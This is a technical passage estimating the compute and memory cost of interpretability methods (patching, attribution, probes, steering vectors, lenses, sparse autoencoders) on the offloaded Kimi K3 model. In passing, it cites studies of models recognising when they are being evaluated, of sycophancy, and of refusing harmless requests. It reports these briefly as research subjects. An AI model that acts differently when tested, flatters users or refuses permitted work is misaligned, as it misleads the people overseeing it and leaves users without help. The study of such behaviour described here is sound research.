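Training needs far more memory than interpretability does. According to MegaTrain, each parameter takes at least 12 bytes during training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer state (running averages used to choose the next step). K3 would need about 34 TB. With frozen weights, the researcher needs no optimizer state and computes gradients only for the activations, so no weight gradients have to be copied back to CPU memory. The model itself still takes up 1.56 TB.

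MegaTrain is good evidence that backward passes work with streamed weights. It trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200, a data-centre GPU, with 1.5 TB of CPU memory. Throughput fell by 31% when it didn't fetch the next layer while computing the current one. On a mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.99% after training with MegaTrain and 88.91% after ordinary training in PyTorch. But similar scores after training don't show that individual gradients are exact, and the comparison stopped at 14 billion parameters. A gradient study therefore needs its own check, such as changing one activation slightly in a small FP32 model and comparing the change in the output with the change that the gradient predicts.

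#### Complications in K3

K3's attention residuals make the backward loop longer. Each block total feeds into many later layers, so the software has to add up the gradients from all of them before it reaches the block that produced the total. `g` therefore becomes up to nine vectors per token.

The rerun must also use the same experts as the forward pass. Rounding can change which experts are selected, so it is safest to save the selection and force the rerun to use it.

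Rounding inside the model also complicates gradient calculations. SGLang's guide says that K3 rounds the experts' inputs to 8 bits. A very small change in an input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the true gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to calculate gradients as if rounding left the inputs unchanged. Gradient results for K3's experts are therefore approximations, and researchers should check the important ones by editing activations directly.

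### Published uses

No published interpretability study of a model above 100 billion parameters appears to have used offloading. The nearest example is *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which recorded activations from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Accelerate had split between a 32 GB GPU and the CPU. The study ran its 70-billion-parameter models on two 80 GB GPUs.

People have run larger models with offloading for other purposes. Yang and Armour measured the speed and energy use of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with 91% of its weights in CPU memory. The runs of Llama-3.1-405B with fpwap and DeepSeek-V3 with lmprobe extracted activations, but they were tests of the software.

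Researchers who study the internals of very large models usually have enough GPUs to hold them:

| Work | Model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| *Reading Between the Dots* | Kimi K2, compressed to 4 bits | 4 H200 GPUs |
| *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* | Llama-3.1-405B | 96 A100 GPUs |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking | Inference servers |

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) saved activations from every layer and also moved part of one prompt's KV cache into another prompt's run. An offloaded model could do the same without the extra compression, but more slowly. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) trained lenses, which are small additions that improve on the logit lens. Its 405B run lasted only eight training steps. Lens training doesn't need a backward pass through the model's layers, because the gradients pass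 only through the lens and the output matrix. A researcher could therefore collect the activations once with offloading, then train the lenses on a single GPU.

Goodfire needed far more speed than offloading can provide. At 100 tokens per second, its 3 billion tokens would have taken about a year, so it aimed for tens of thousands per second. *vLLM-Lens*, which records and steers activations on many GPUs, serves the same kind of user. Researchers without such hardware can sometimes use NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs and runs nnsight experiments that researchers send in. Its largest example is Llama 3.1 405B. If NDIF supports a model, using it is likely to be faster and easier than offloading.

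A first offloaded study of K3 would therefore have no published example to follow. Forward passes seem low-risk because a desktop computer has already extracted activations from a 405-billion-parameter model in 12 minutes. Backward passes are less certain because the largest demonstration, MegaTrain's, used a 120-billion-parameter model, and K3's attention residuals need new code. So the comparison with ordinary PyTorch on a few of K3's layers before the full run should cover gradients as well as activations.

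## Circuit studies on a single prompt

In a circuit study, researchers argue that a small part of a model, the circuit, causes a particular behaviour. A circuit consists of components and the connections between them. The components can be layers, attention heads (parallel units in a layer's attention), experts or single neurons. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and researchers still test new methods on it.

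Finding a circuit takes many runs of almost the same short prompt. With offloading, how long this takes depends on whether those runs can share one full read of the weights or whether each run needs the previous one's result before it can start.

### Patching every layer and position in Kimi K3

In activation patching, the run that supplies the activation and the run that receives it use prompts that differ in one detail, such as which name appears twice. Researchers usually measure the output with M, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one:

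effect of a component = M(original prompt, with the component's activation from the contrast prompt) − M(original prompt)

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, use this direction, which tests whether the model needs the component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, copies activations from the original run into the contrast run. He considers this the stronger test because it can show that a single activation is enough to restore the right answer.

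K3 has 93 layers, so patching the state after each layer at each position of a 20-token prompt, using a contrast prompt of the same length, gives 93 × 20 = 1,860 variants. Reading the full weights from CPU memory takes 31 seconds, so the experiment takes 16 hours if each variant needs its own read. If all the variants run in one batch, they share a single read. They total 37,200 tokens, which the GPU can process in 39 seconds, so the experiment takes 39 seconds if loading and computing overlap fully and 70 seconds if they don't overlap at all. The two source prompts can go in the same batch.

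These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The hardware is the same as in the earlier estimates, with weights arriving from CPU memory at 50 GB/s and a GPU that completes 200 trillion operations per second.
- Each patch replaces everything K3 passes on at that position, which is up to nine vectors. The waiting tokens then take up at most 4.8 GB.
- The software loads every expert. With even routing, 20 tokens would use only about 30% of the experts in each layer, so a program that loaded just those could finish a single run in about 11 seconds and all 1,860 runs in under six hours.

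If each variant joins the batch at the layer where its patch goes in, the computing time falls by half. With full overlap, the experiment then takes about 32 seconds, barely longer than one unpatched run.

Some of the patches can't change anything. If the prompts first differ at token 12, the activations at the first 11 tokens are the same in both runs. These patches are still a useful check, because any effect must come from rounding or a bug.

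Long prompts take much more computing. A 1,000-token prompt has 93,000 combinations of layer and position, and each variant is 1,000 tokens long. Even if each variant joins at the layer where it is patched, running them all on K3 takes about 13 hours of computing. Dividing the prompt into 20 segments and patching a whole segment at a time reduces this to about 16 minutes.

### Methods that need one to three reads

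Patching a component changes the input of every later component. Edge patching changes only one connection, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain. It replaces the sender's contribution to the input of one chosen receiver:

receiver's input = usual input − sender's output on the original prompt + sender's output on the contrast prompt

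In K3, the sender's output is part of a block total, so the software has to change that total for the one receiver and recompute the weighted average.

Path patching extends edge patching to a chain of components and keeps everything outside the chain at its original values. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers can test only a selection. Because every chain runs from earlier layers to later ones, many edge and path patches can share one forward read of the weights.

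A researcher can treat K3 as 188 components: the embedding, the output and the two halves of each layer. Each component can feed every later one, which makes 188 × 187 ÷ 2 = 17,578 connections. Testing them all on a 20-token prompt takes about two minutes, because most variants only need to be computed from a late layer onward. The activations take up about 45 GB of CPU memory.

Computation becomes the bottleneck when the components are smaller. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) counts 386,713 connections between the attention heads and MLP blocks (the second halves of the layers) of Llama-3.2-1B. Testing that many in K3 would take about 45 minutes, and K3 probably has far more connections.

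#### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the exact tests with an estimate based on gradients:

estimated effect = (contrast activation − original activation) · gradient of M on the original prompt

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components. Both forward passes can use the same read of the weights, so the method reads the full weights twice, which takes about a minute from CPU memory. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a version for connections between components, multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

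Nanda estimated that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. With offloading, this advantage disappears for coarse tests. Attribution patching has to read the weights twice, which takes a minute. In that time, a single forward read is enough to run more than 5,000 exact patches of a 20-token prompt, without gradient code. Attribution patching is still worthwhile for very small components, such as neurons. A 20-token prompt activates roughly 100 million neurons in K3's routed experts, and patching each one separately would take over a week.

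The estimates can also be badly wrong. Nanda found them decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Most of the error comes from how the later layers respond to the patch. Zhang and Wang found that curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature. Their correction calculates the first term with one more backward pass, and a version that splits the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. With offloading, patching the doubtful components exactly is easier, since each exact patch needs only another copy of the prompt in a forward read.

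Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine both approaches. They estimate every effect, then measure 256 components per layer exactly. Some of these components are a representative sample, and the median error in that sample is used to correct the estimates for all the unmeasured components. The rest are the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave errors 17 to 26% lower than measuring only the components with the largest estimates. On K3, the whole procedure would take about five minutes and three reads, two for the estimates and one for about 24,000 exact patches.

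#### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the model at one point, but a patch moves an activation some distance from it. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version of EAP, therefore averages the gradient at m points between the two prompts:

score = (original activation − contrast activation) · (1/m) Σ gradient of M at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1 to m

Here z and z′ are the embeddings of the original and contrast prompts. The m mixed inputs can be processed like m more copies of the prompt, so they can share the same two reads. With five steps and a 20-token prompt, they add 100 tokens. Interpolating separately for every component takes far more computation, which is probably why Zhang and Wang say integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters.

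Most of the 2025 and 2026 studies described below use EAP-IG. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves on it by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, which needs no extra reads. Nobody appears to have tested either method on a model like K3. The mixed embeddings don't correspond to real tokens, so K3's router may send them to experts that neither prompt uses.

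### Methods that remain slow

ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole model and removes connections one at a time, working backwards from the output. It removes a connection if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold τ:

KL(full model, circuit without the connection) − KL(full model, current circuit) < τ

Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* points out that ACDC needs one forward pass per connection, because each decision changes the circuit that the next test starts from. For K3's 17,578 connections, those passes would take more than six days with the weights in CPU memory and 25 days with them on a fast disk.

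Processing more tokens per read of the weights can shorten the search. Each test has only two outcomes, so a program can run the circuits needed for both in advance. Looking ten decisions ahead requires 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 versions of the circuit. With a 20-token prompt, that is 20,460 tokens, which is below K3's break-even count. The search then makes the same decisions with a tenth as many reads and takes about 15 hours. Restarting from a saved state at the receiver's layer would reduce this to about five hours.

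Testing all the connections into one component together and then removing the weak ones at once would take under an hour with such restarts. But if two connections can replace each other, both may look unimportant, and the program would then remove both.

#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to an answer and how they affected each other. It relies on transcoders, which are replacement layers that imitate a model's MLP blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, both from 2026, describe the procedure:

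1. Replace each MLP block with its transcoder and add the difference between their outputs, so that the model's answer to this prompt stays the same.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for this prompt. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is then linear.
3. Calculate the effect of feature s on feature t as the activation of s × (output vector of s · J · input vector of t), where J describes how the frozen model carries a change from one to the other.
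4. Remove the weak connections.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the third step to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs use too much memory. With K3, many features could share each backward pass. These passes would skip the experts, which the transcoders have replaced, and need only K3's other weights. Those weights total about 110 GB and take about two seconds to load. If the software updates its ranking of influential features as it works, each update needs another pass.

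The graph would therefore take minutes to compute. Training the transcoders is slower because it requires activations from many texts. The transcoders' quality also limits what the graph can show, because anything they fail to reproduce ends up in the error terms. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts to turn the graph into a final circuit.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid both transcoders and patching. Their method, ACC++, uses a single forward pass to find which earlier outputs made a head attend to a particular token. It removes the most important contributions until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that produced those contributions. For an offloaded model, this would require reading all the weights once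 and the attention weights a second time. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block's output, and 69 of K3's layers have no ordinary attention pattern to explain, so the method would need substantial changes to work on K3.

The table compares the costs for K3, assuming a 20-token prompt and weights in CPU memory.

| Method | Full weight reads | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, one variant per run | 1,860 | 16 hours |
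| Activation patching, all variants together | 1 | 1 minute |
| Edge patching, 17,578 connections | 1 | 2 minutes |
| Attribution patching or EAP | 2 | 1 minute |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 2 | 1 minute |
| Attribution patching with 256 exact tests per layer | 3 | 5 minutes |
| ACDC, one decision per read | 17,578 | 6 days |
| ACDC, ten decisions per read | 1,758 | 15 hours |
| Attribution graph, with transcoders already available | 1, plus backward passes without the experts | a few minutes |

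### What one prompt can show

If patching one activation changes K3's answer from "John" to "Mary", that activation affects the answer to this prompt. A researcher can repeat the run to confirm the effect, and one confirmed case refutes a claim that the model never works this way. But a single prompt can't show how often the mechanism operates, or whether it operates when the wording changes.

The logit difference between two answers on a single prompt can partly reflect a bias toward one of them. In Nanda's IOI example, GPT-2 Small gives "John" a logit about 1 higher than "Mary" whatever the sentence means, while the total difference he was explaining was about 3. Swapping the roles of the two names and averaging the results cancels this bias.

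Scores for whole circuits are less reliable than single patches. A common one is faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that remains when the researcher disables everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = logit difference of the circuit ÷ logit difference of the full model × 100%

The original IOI study reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit but varied how they disabled the rest of the model. They replaced the activations of either whole components or single connections, using averages or activations from another prompt, at all tokens or only some. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores also differed widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent.

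Wu and colleagues explain most of the extreme values. Their version of the score divides by the difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts. When those outputs are nearly the same, the denominator is close to zero and a small error produces an extreme score. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections was off by 0.27, where 0 is perfect, and some larger circuits were off by about 80.

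Wu and Barez limit the score to between 0 and 1, which removes the absurd values, but calculating the score still involves dividing by the same small number. For a single prompt, it is better to choose a pair that the model clearly distinguishes and to report the raw logit differences as well as the ratio.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the data or the settings change. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks. They first measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 Small exactly, without gradients. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half its mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so a connection's score on one prompt poorly predicted its score on another.

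They then compared whole circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 when they resampled the same prompts with replacement, 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. Resampling leaves out about a third of the prompts each time, which may be why it changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did.

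The settings mattered even more. In one case, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations they used, and the Jaccard index between the two resulting circuits fell to 0.086. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three.

These numbers probably exaggerate how unstable a good circuit would be. On IOI, the circuits from the instruction-tuned Llama model had only 3 to 12 connections, and even two circuits of seven connections that share five have an index of only 0.56. The Llama circuits were also poor, giving a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. But circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, which is a bad sign for K3.

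#### Different wording, different circuits

Wu and colleagues found much larger differences between wordings. They traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 Small matched verbs to their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups that shared almost no circuitry with each other, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Méloux and colleagues may have missed such differences because they averaged scores over a whole dataset before extracting each circuit.

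In Franco and colleagues' IOI tests, GPT-2 Small's circuits depended mainly on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended mainly on the wording. One GPT-2 head copied the right name in both orders but used different information to find it. When the right name came second, the head relied on a signal for the second item in a pair. Finding the same head in two prompts therefore doesn't prove that the model used the same mechanism.

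Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants, using four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

In one task, the prompt listed objects in boxes and the model had to recall what a given box contained. A circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

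Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily solve this problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic questions with the box task, they got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, even though the circuit found for each task alone failed on the other. A good average score can therefore hide two mechanisms in one circuit. This favors tracing prompts one at a time, as long as there are enough to compare.

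#### The size of the components matters

Findings about attention heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts more often than findings about neurons. Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They counted a component as part of a task's circuit if it appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit included a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks in each example's circuit, but only 3.9% of the neurons.

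The large components, however, were rarely specific to the task. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. An MLP block that is important on one prompt will probably matter on similar prompts, but it may matter just as much for other tasks. Neuron circuits were more task-specific.

The choice of method had a large effect here too. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and from RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56.

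A single expert is smaller than a block but larger than a neuron. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* examined one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model that seemed important for recalling facts. Patching it helped more than patching any other active expert in the layer in 53 of 115 test cases, but in most cases another expert mattered more.

The choice of contrast prompts can also determine whether a search finds a useful circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts fixed and varied the contrasts on Gemma-2-2B. For a multiple-choice test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), contrasts from ordinary web or Wikipedia text produced circuits that were useless for changing the behaviour, because the text wasn't in multiple-choice format.

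### Adding paraphrases and controls to the same read

An offloaded study can measure this variation directly, because extra prompts add little time below the break-even count.

One practical plan takes two reads of the model's weights. In the first, the researcher patches every layer and position of one prompt and picks the five most important patches. In the second, they test those patches on 100 other versions of the prompt, written in advance. Each version needs 12 copies: the original, its contrast, five patches and five control patches. At 20 tokens per copy, the total is 24,000 tokens, which K3 can still process in about 31 seconds.

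The 100 versions should include different sentence templates and both orders of the names, since prompts that differ only in a few words could all use the same circuit. Some should come from unrelated tasks, to check whether the component matters regardless of the task. Each control patch should resemble the real one. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) compares its chosen expert with the active expert whose router weight is closest to it, and scales both patches to the same size. For larger circuits, Li and Subramani use a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit.

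Paraphrases can also help find a circuit for the original prompt. Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG could fail on an IOI sentence but succeed on its paraphrases, and the circuits found from the paraphrases then worked on the original. Their method therefore scores several paraphrases and keeps the circuit that best reproduces the original answer. On multiple-choice exam questions, it recovered about 60% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's performance with 1.3% of the model's connections. A basic version would need three reads on K3, two to score all the paraphrases and one to test all the resulting circuits.

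If the researcher saves the scores for each prompt, an ordinary computer can check a circuit's stability by resampling the prompts, with no further reads. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling at least 100 times and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Comparing several scoring methods takes at most a few more reads and is worth doing because the methods can produce very different circuits.

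Even 100 versions cover only the kinds of wording the researcher thought to include. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the possible templates are practically unlimited. Researchers should therefore publish the list of templates they covered, with separate results for each.

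## Probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries

Probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries require activations from many different texts, whereas circuit studies run many edited copies of a few prompts. The texts don't depend on one another, so each read of the weights can serve many of them, and the run time depends mainly on the total number of tokens.

Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, so a GPU that performs 200 trillion operations per second can process at most 960 tokens per second, or 83 million per day. Researchers who need activations from only one layer can stop the forward pass there. If that layer is in the middle of the model, this roughly halves the times below.

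### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation vector h:

score = w · h + b

Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. With 2,000 statements of 50 tokens each, K3 must process 100,000 tokens, which takes 104 seconds of computing. Reading the weights from a fast disk takes 122 seconds, so the whole run takes two to four minutes, depending on how much the reading and computing overlap. This one run is enough to train a probe on every layer. A script that runs one statement at a time would need almost three days, because it would read the weights again for each statement.

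Some probes need far more text. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) used 36,308 examples with 28 emotion labels, which would take K3 about half an hour at 50 tokens each. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trained a probe to predict how complex a text is, using 250,000 training texts and 10,000 test texts of 1,024 tokens each, and kept only the final token's vector. On K3 those vectors would take up less than 4 GB, but computing them would take 3.2 days. Keeping only the final vector saves storage but not time, because the model still has to process every token before it. Using shorter texts would reduce the time.

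#### How many examples a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that followed the user's instruction. The training sets contained 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models. Checkervarty measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

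On Gemma 3 27B, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and at most 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction following, the AUROC fell by 0.076 to 0.208.

The difference came mostly from how well training on one kind of conversation carried over to another. Instruction following, for example, can fail because the model refuses a harmless request or because it ignores a new document. Checkervarty also trained probes on real conversations of every kind except the one used in the test. For high-stakes situations, these probes achieved 95% of the improvement from training on all kinds, but for instruction following they achieved only 51%.

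This leads to a rough rule for planning. If a property has K kinds of examples, and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, the study needs about R times as many examples as a single kind would:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 if training the probe on some kinds prepares it perfectly for the others (T = 1), and K if it doesn't help at all (T = 0.5). With six kinds and the T of 0.59 measured on real instruction data, the rule gives an R of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The rule was accurate to within a factor of two on 12 of 14 real test sets but only 8 of 13 generated ones, and it is based on only three properties.

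Offloading can handle all of this. The conversations had at most 1,024 tokens, so K3 could process 590 of them in about ten minutes and all 6,462 test conversations in under two hours.

### How far to trust a probe's score

A probe's accuracy on a test set is an estimate of its accuracy on all texts of the same sort. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent examples, the 95% margin of error is about:

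1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

| Test statements of 50 tokens | Margin at 90% accuracy | Margin at 60% accuracy | Time on K3 from a fast disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | ±13.6 points | 2 min |
| 100 | ±5.9 | ±9.6 | 2 min |
| 400 | ±2.9 | ±4.8 | 2 min |
| 2,000 | ±1.3 | ±2.1 | 2 min |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 | 9 min |

Cutting the test from 2,000 statements to 50 makes the margin of error more than six times as wide and saves no time, because running K3 still requires reading all its weights. The formula also fails for perfect scores, since a probe that gets all 50 statements right could still have a true accuracy of about 94%.

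Choosing the best layer adds another error. If 93 probes, one per layer, guessed independently on the same 100 yes-or-no statements, the best would still score about 62%. Real probes from neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the researcher should still choose the layer on one set of texts and report the score on another. *Compression of Emotion* used 70% of its examples for training, 15% for choosing the probe's settings and 15% for the final score.

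#### More dimensions than examples

K3's vectors have 7,168 numbers. A linear probe with that many weights can usually fit any labelling of up to 7,169 examples perfectly, even a random one. With twice as many examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. A perfect score on 1,600 training statements is therefore no evidence that K3 represents truth.

The score on held-out statements remains valid, but overfitting usually makes it too low. In *Before the Choice* (2026), for example, the vectors had 5,376 numbers, and the score on one control task rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A researcher who had stopped at 218 examples might have concluded that the model barely represented the information.

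Checkervarty's probes used a penalty on large weights and early stopping. Both reduce overfitting, which helps explain why 80 examples could be enough on vectors of the same size. A useful check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and confirm that its held-out accuracy falls to chance. This needs no further passes through K3.

#### Many texts on one topic

The margin of error also assumes that the test examples are independent. Twenty statements about the capital cities of Europe are closer to one example than to twenty if the probe tends to get them all right or all wrong. With m statements per topic, the effective number of examples is:

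n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the probe's results on two statements from the same topic. For 400 test statements on 20 topics and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent statements is 60, and the margin of error at 90% accuracy grows from ±2.9 to ±7.6 points. Adding new topics reduces the margin much more than adding statements to old ones. The 2,625 training examples in *Before the Choice* came from 226 families, so their effective number was probably far lower than 2,625.

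If the same topic appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the topic, so each topic should appear in only one set. Pairing each prompt with a positive and a negative reply also helps. Checkervarty did this in three of the four harmful-reply test sets, so a probe that recognised only the topic would score at chance on those sets.

The effect of a smaller sample on a probe study depends on what the researcher cuts. Removing random test examples only makes the score less precise. Removing random training examples lowers the score, so a good score is still valid evidence, but a poor one no longer shows that the information is missing. If the researcher removes whole topics or kinds of text, the study can't claim that the probe works on them.

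### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual way to find one is to run contrasting texts and subtract the averages:

v = average activation with the property − average activation without it

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) calculated such directions from texts about being tested and texts about real use. It used six datasets and obtained 480 directions, one for each dataset at each of the model's 80 layers. On K3, processing a thousand pairs of 50-token texts would again take about two minutes and give a vector for every layer.

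Using fewer pairs makes the vector noisier. If the noise in a single pair's difference is s times as long as the true difference, the average difference over n pairs has a cosine similarity of roughly 1 ÷ √(1 + s²/n) with the true direction. With s = 10, that gives 0.30 for 10 pairs, 0.71 for 100 and 0.95 for 1,000. Since s is unknown in practice, the researcher can calculate one vector from each half of the pairs and check whether the two point the same way.

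If the two groups also differ in some irrelevant way, such as length, averaging over more pairs only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. The 2025 study therefore compared its directions with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions.

Testing whether the vector changes what the model writes takes longer than calculating it, because the researcher has to generate text, often at several steering strengths. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) mentions a steering method whose developers tuned its strength over about 100 generated answers. Generating 100 answers of 200 tokens in parallel with K3 would require 200 consecutive reads of the weights, which would take 1.7 hours from CPU memory or nearly seven hours from a fast disk.

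A first test is much faster with fixed texts. The researcher adds the vector to the model's activations as it reads a multiple-choice question and measures how the answer probabilities change. Testing five strengths at all 93 layers on 20 questions of 50 tokens each takes at most eight minutes with K3. This can rule out vectors that have no effect, but it can't show whether longer answers stay coherent.

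### Trained lenses

A trained lens improves on the logit lens by correcting each activation before applying the output matrix, which brings the result closer to the model's final prediction. Training it requires no labels, because the target is the model's own next-token probabilities.

Pettyjohn and colleagues report that earlier trained lenses had reached models of at most 20 billion parameters, although they also cite concurrent work on models of up to 32 billion. One obstacle is memory. A full correction for one K3 layer is a matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 numbers, so 93 layers need 4.8 billion parameters, or 57 GB during training. OmniLens, the system that Pettyjohn's team released in August 2026, uses two thin matrices instead:

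corrected activation = h + BAh + b

If A has 64 rows and B has 64 columns, each K3 lens needs 0.92 million parameters, under 2% of the full size. On GPT-2 Small, this made the predictions slightly worse, with an average KL divergence from the model's final prediction of 0.60 instead of 0.54.

The largest complete OmniLens run trained 482 lenses on Llama-3.3-70B with 98 million tokens. It took about 360 machine-hours across 24 machines, each with four A100 GPUs. For K3, the forward passes over that much text would take 28 hours. Saving every layer's vectors would take 131 TB, so the program should train the lenses on each batch and then delete that batch's vectors.

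Training the lenses takes longer than running the model. Each lens scores all 160,000 tokens in K3's vocabulary and calculates a gradient through those scores. For 93 lenses, this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and brings the total to 3.6 days. OmniLens's denser arrangement, with six lenses per layer plus two more overall, would take over two weeks. Scoring only the most probable tokens avoids most of this work, but on GPT-2 Small it made the lenses for the earliest layers much less accurate.

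A lens gradually becomes less accurate as the amount of training text falls. After a quarter of the GPT-2 training, the KL divergence was 12 to 35% above its final value. A greater risk is reading too much into what a lens finds. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the types of component where OmniLens detected the most toxicity tended to be the least useful to edit.

Karvonen and colleagues trained a copy of the model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words, using about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Doing the same with K3 would take about 2.3 days of computation. However, the training steps must run in order and each one reads the weights twice, so smaller batches require more loading. With 1,000 examples per step, computation still takes longer than loading the weights from CPU memory, but with 16, the loading alone would take 45 days.

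### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form:

features f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂f + b₂

loss = |h − reconstruction|² + λ × number of active features

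The function σ sets most features to zero, and λ controls how strongly training favours using few features. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary.

SAEs need much more text than probes because many features are rare. A feature active on one token in a million appears about five times in 5 million tokens and a thousand times in a billion. Published training sets vary widely in size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is near the low end, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) is near the high end, and *DLM-Scope* (2026), *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) are in between. The table shows what the same amounts of text would require on K3.

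| Source of the token count | Tokens | K3 forward passes | Vectors from one K3 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | 5 million | 1.4 hours | 72 GB |
| *DLM-Scope* | 150 million | 1.8 days | 2.2 TB |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* | 500 million | 6 days | 7.2 TB |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 1 billion | 12 days | 14 TB |
| Goodfire | 3 billion | 36 days | 43 TB |
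| *SAE Interprets MoE* | 3.2 billion | 39 days | 46 TB |

Most of these studies used models with under 10 billion parameters. Goodfire, which worked on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for small models but that a model of K2's size needs billions. It gives no measurements for this, but if it is right, 12 days is a low estimate for K3.

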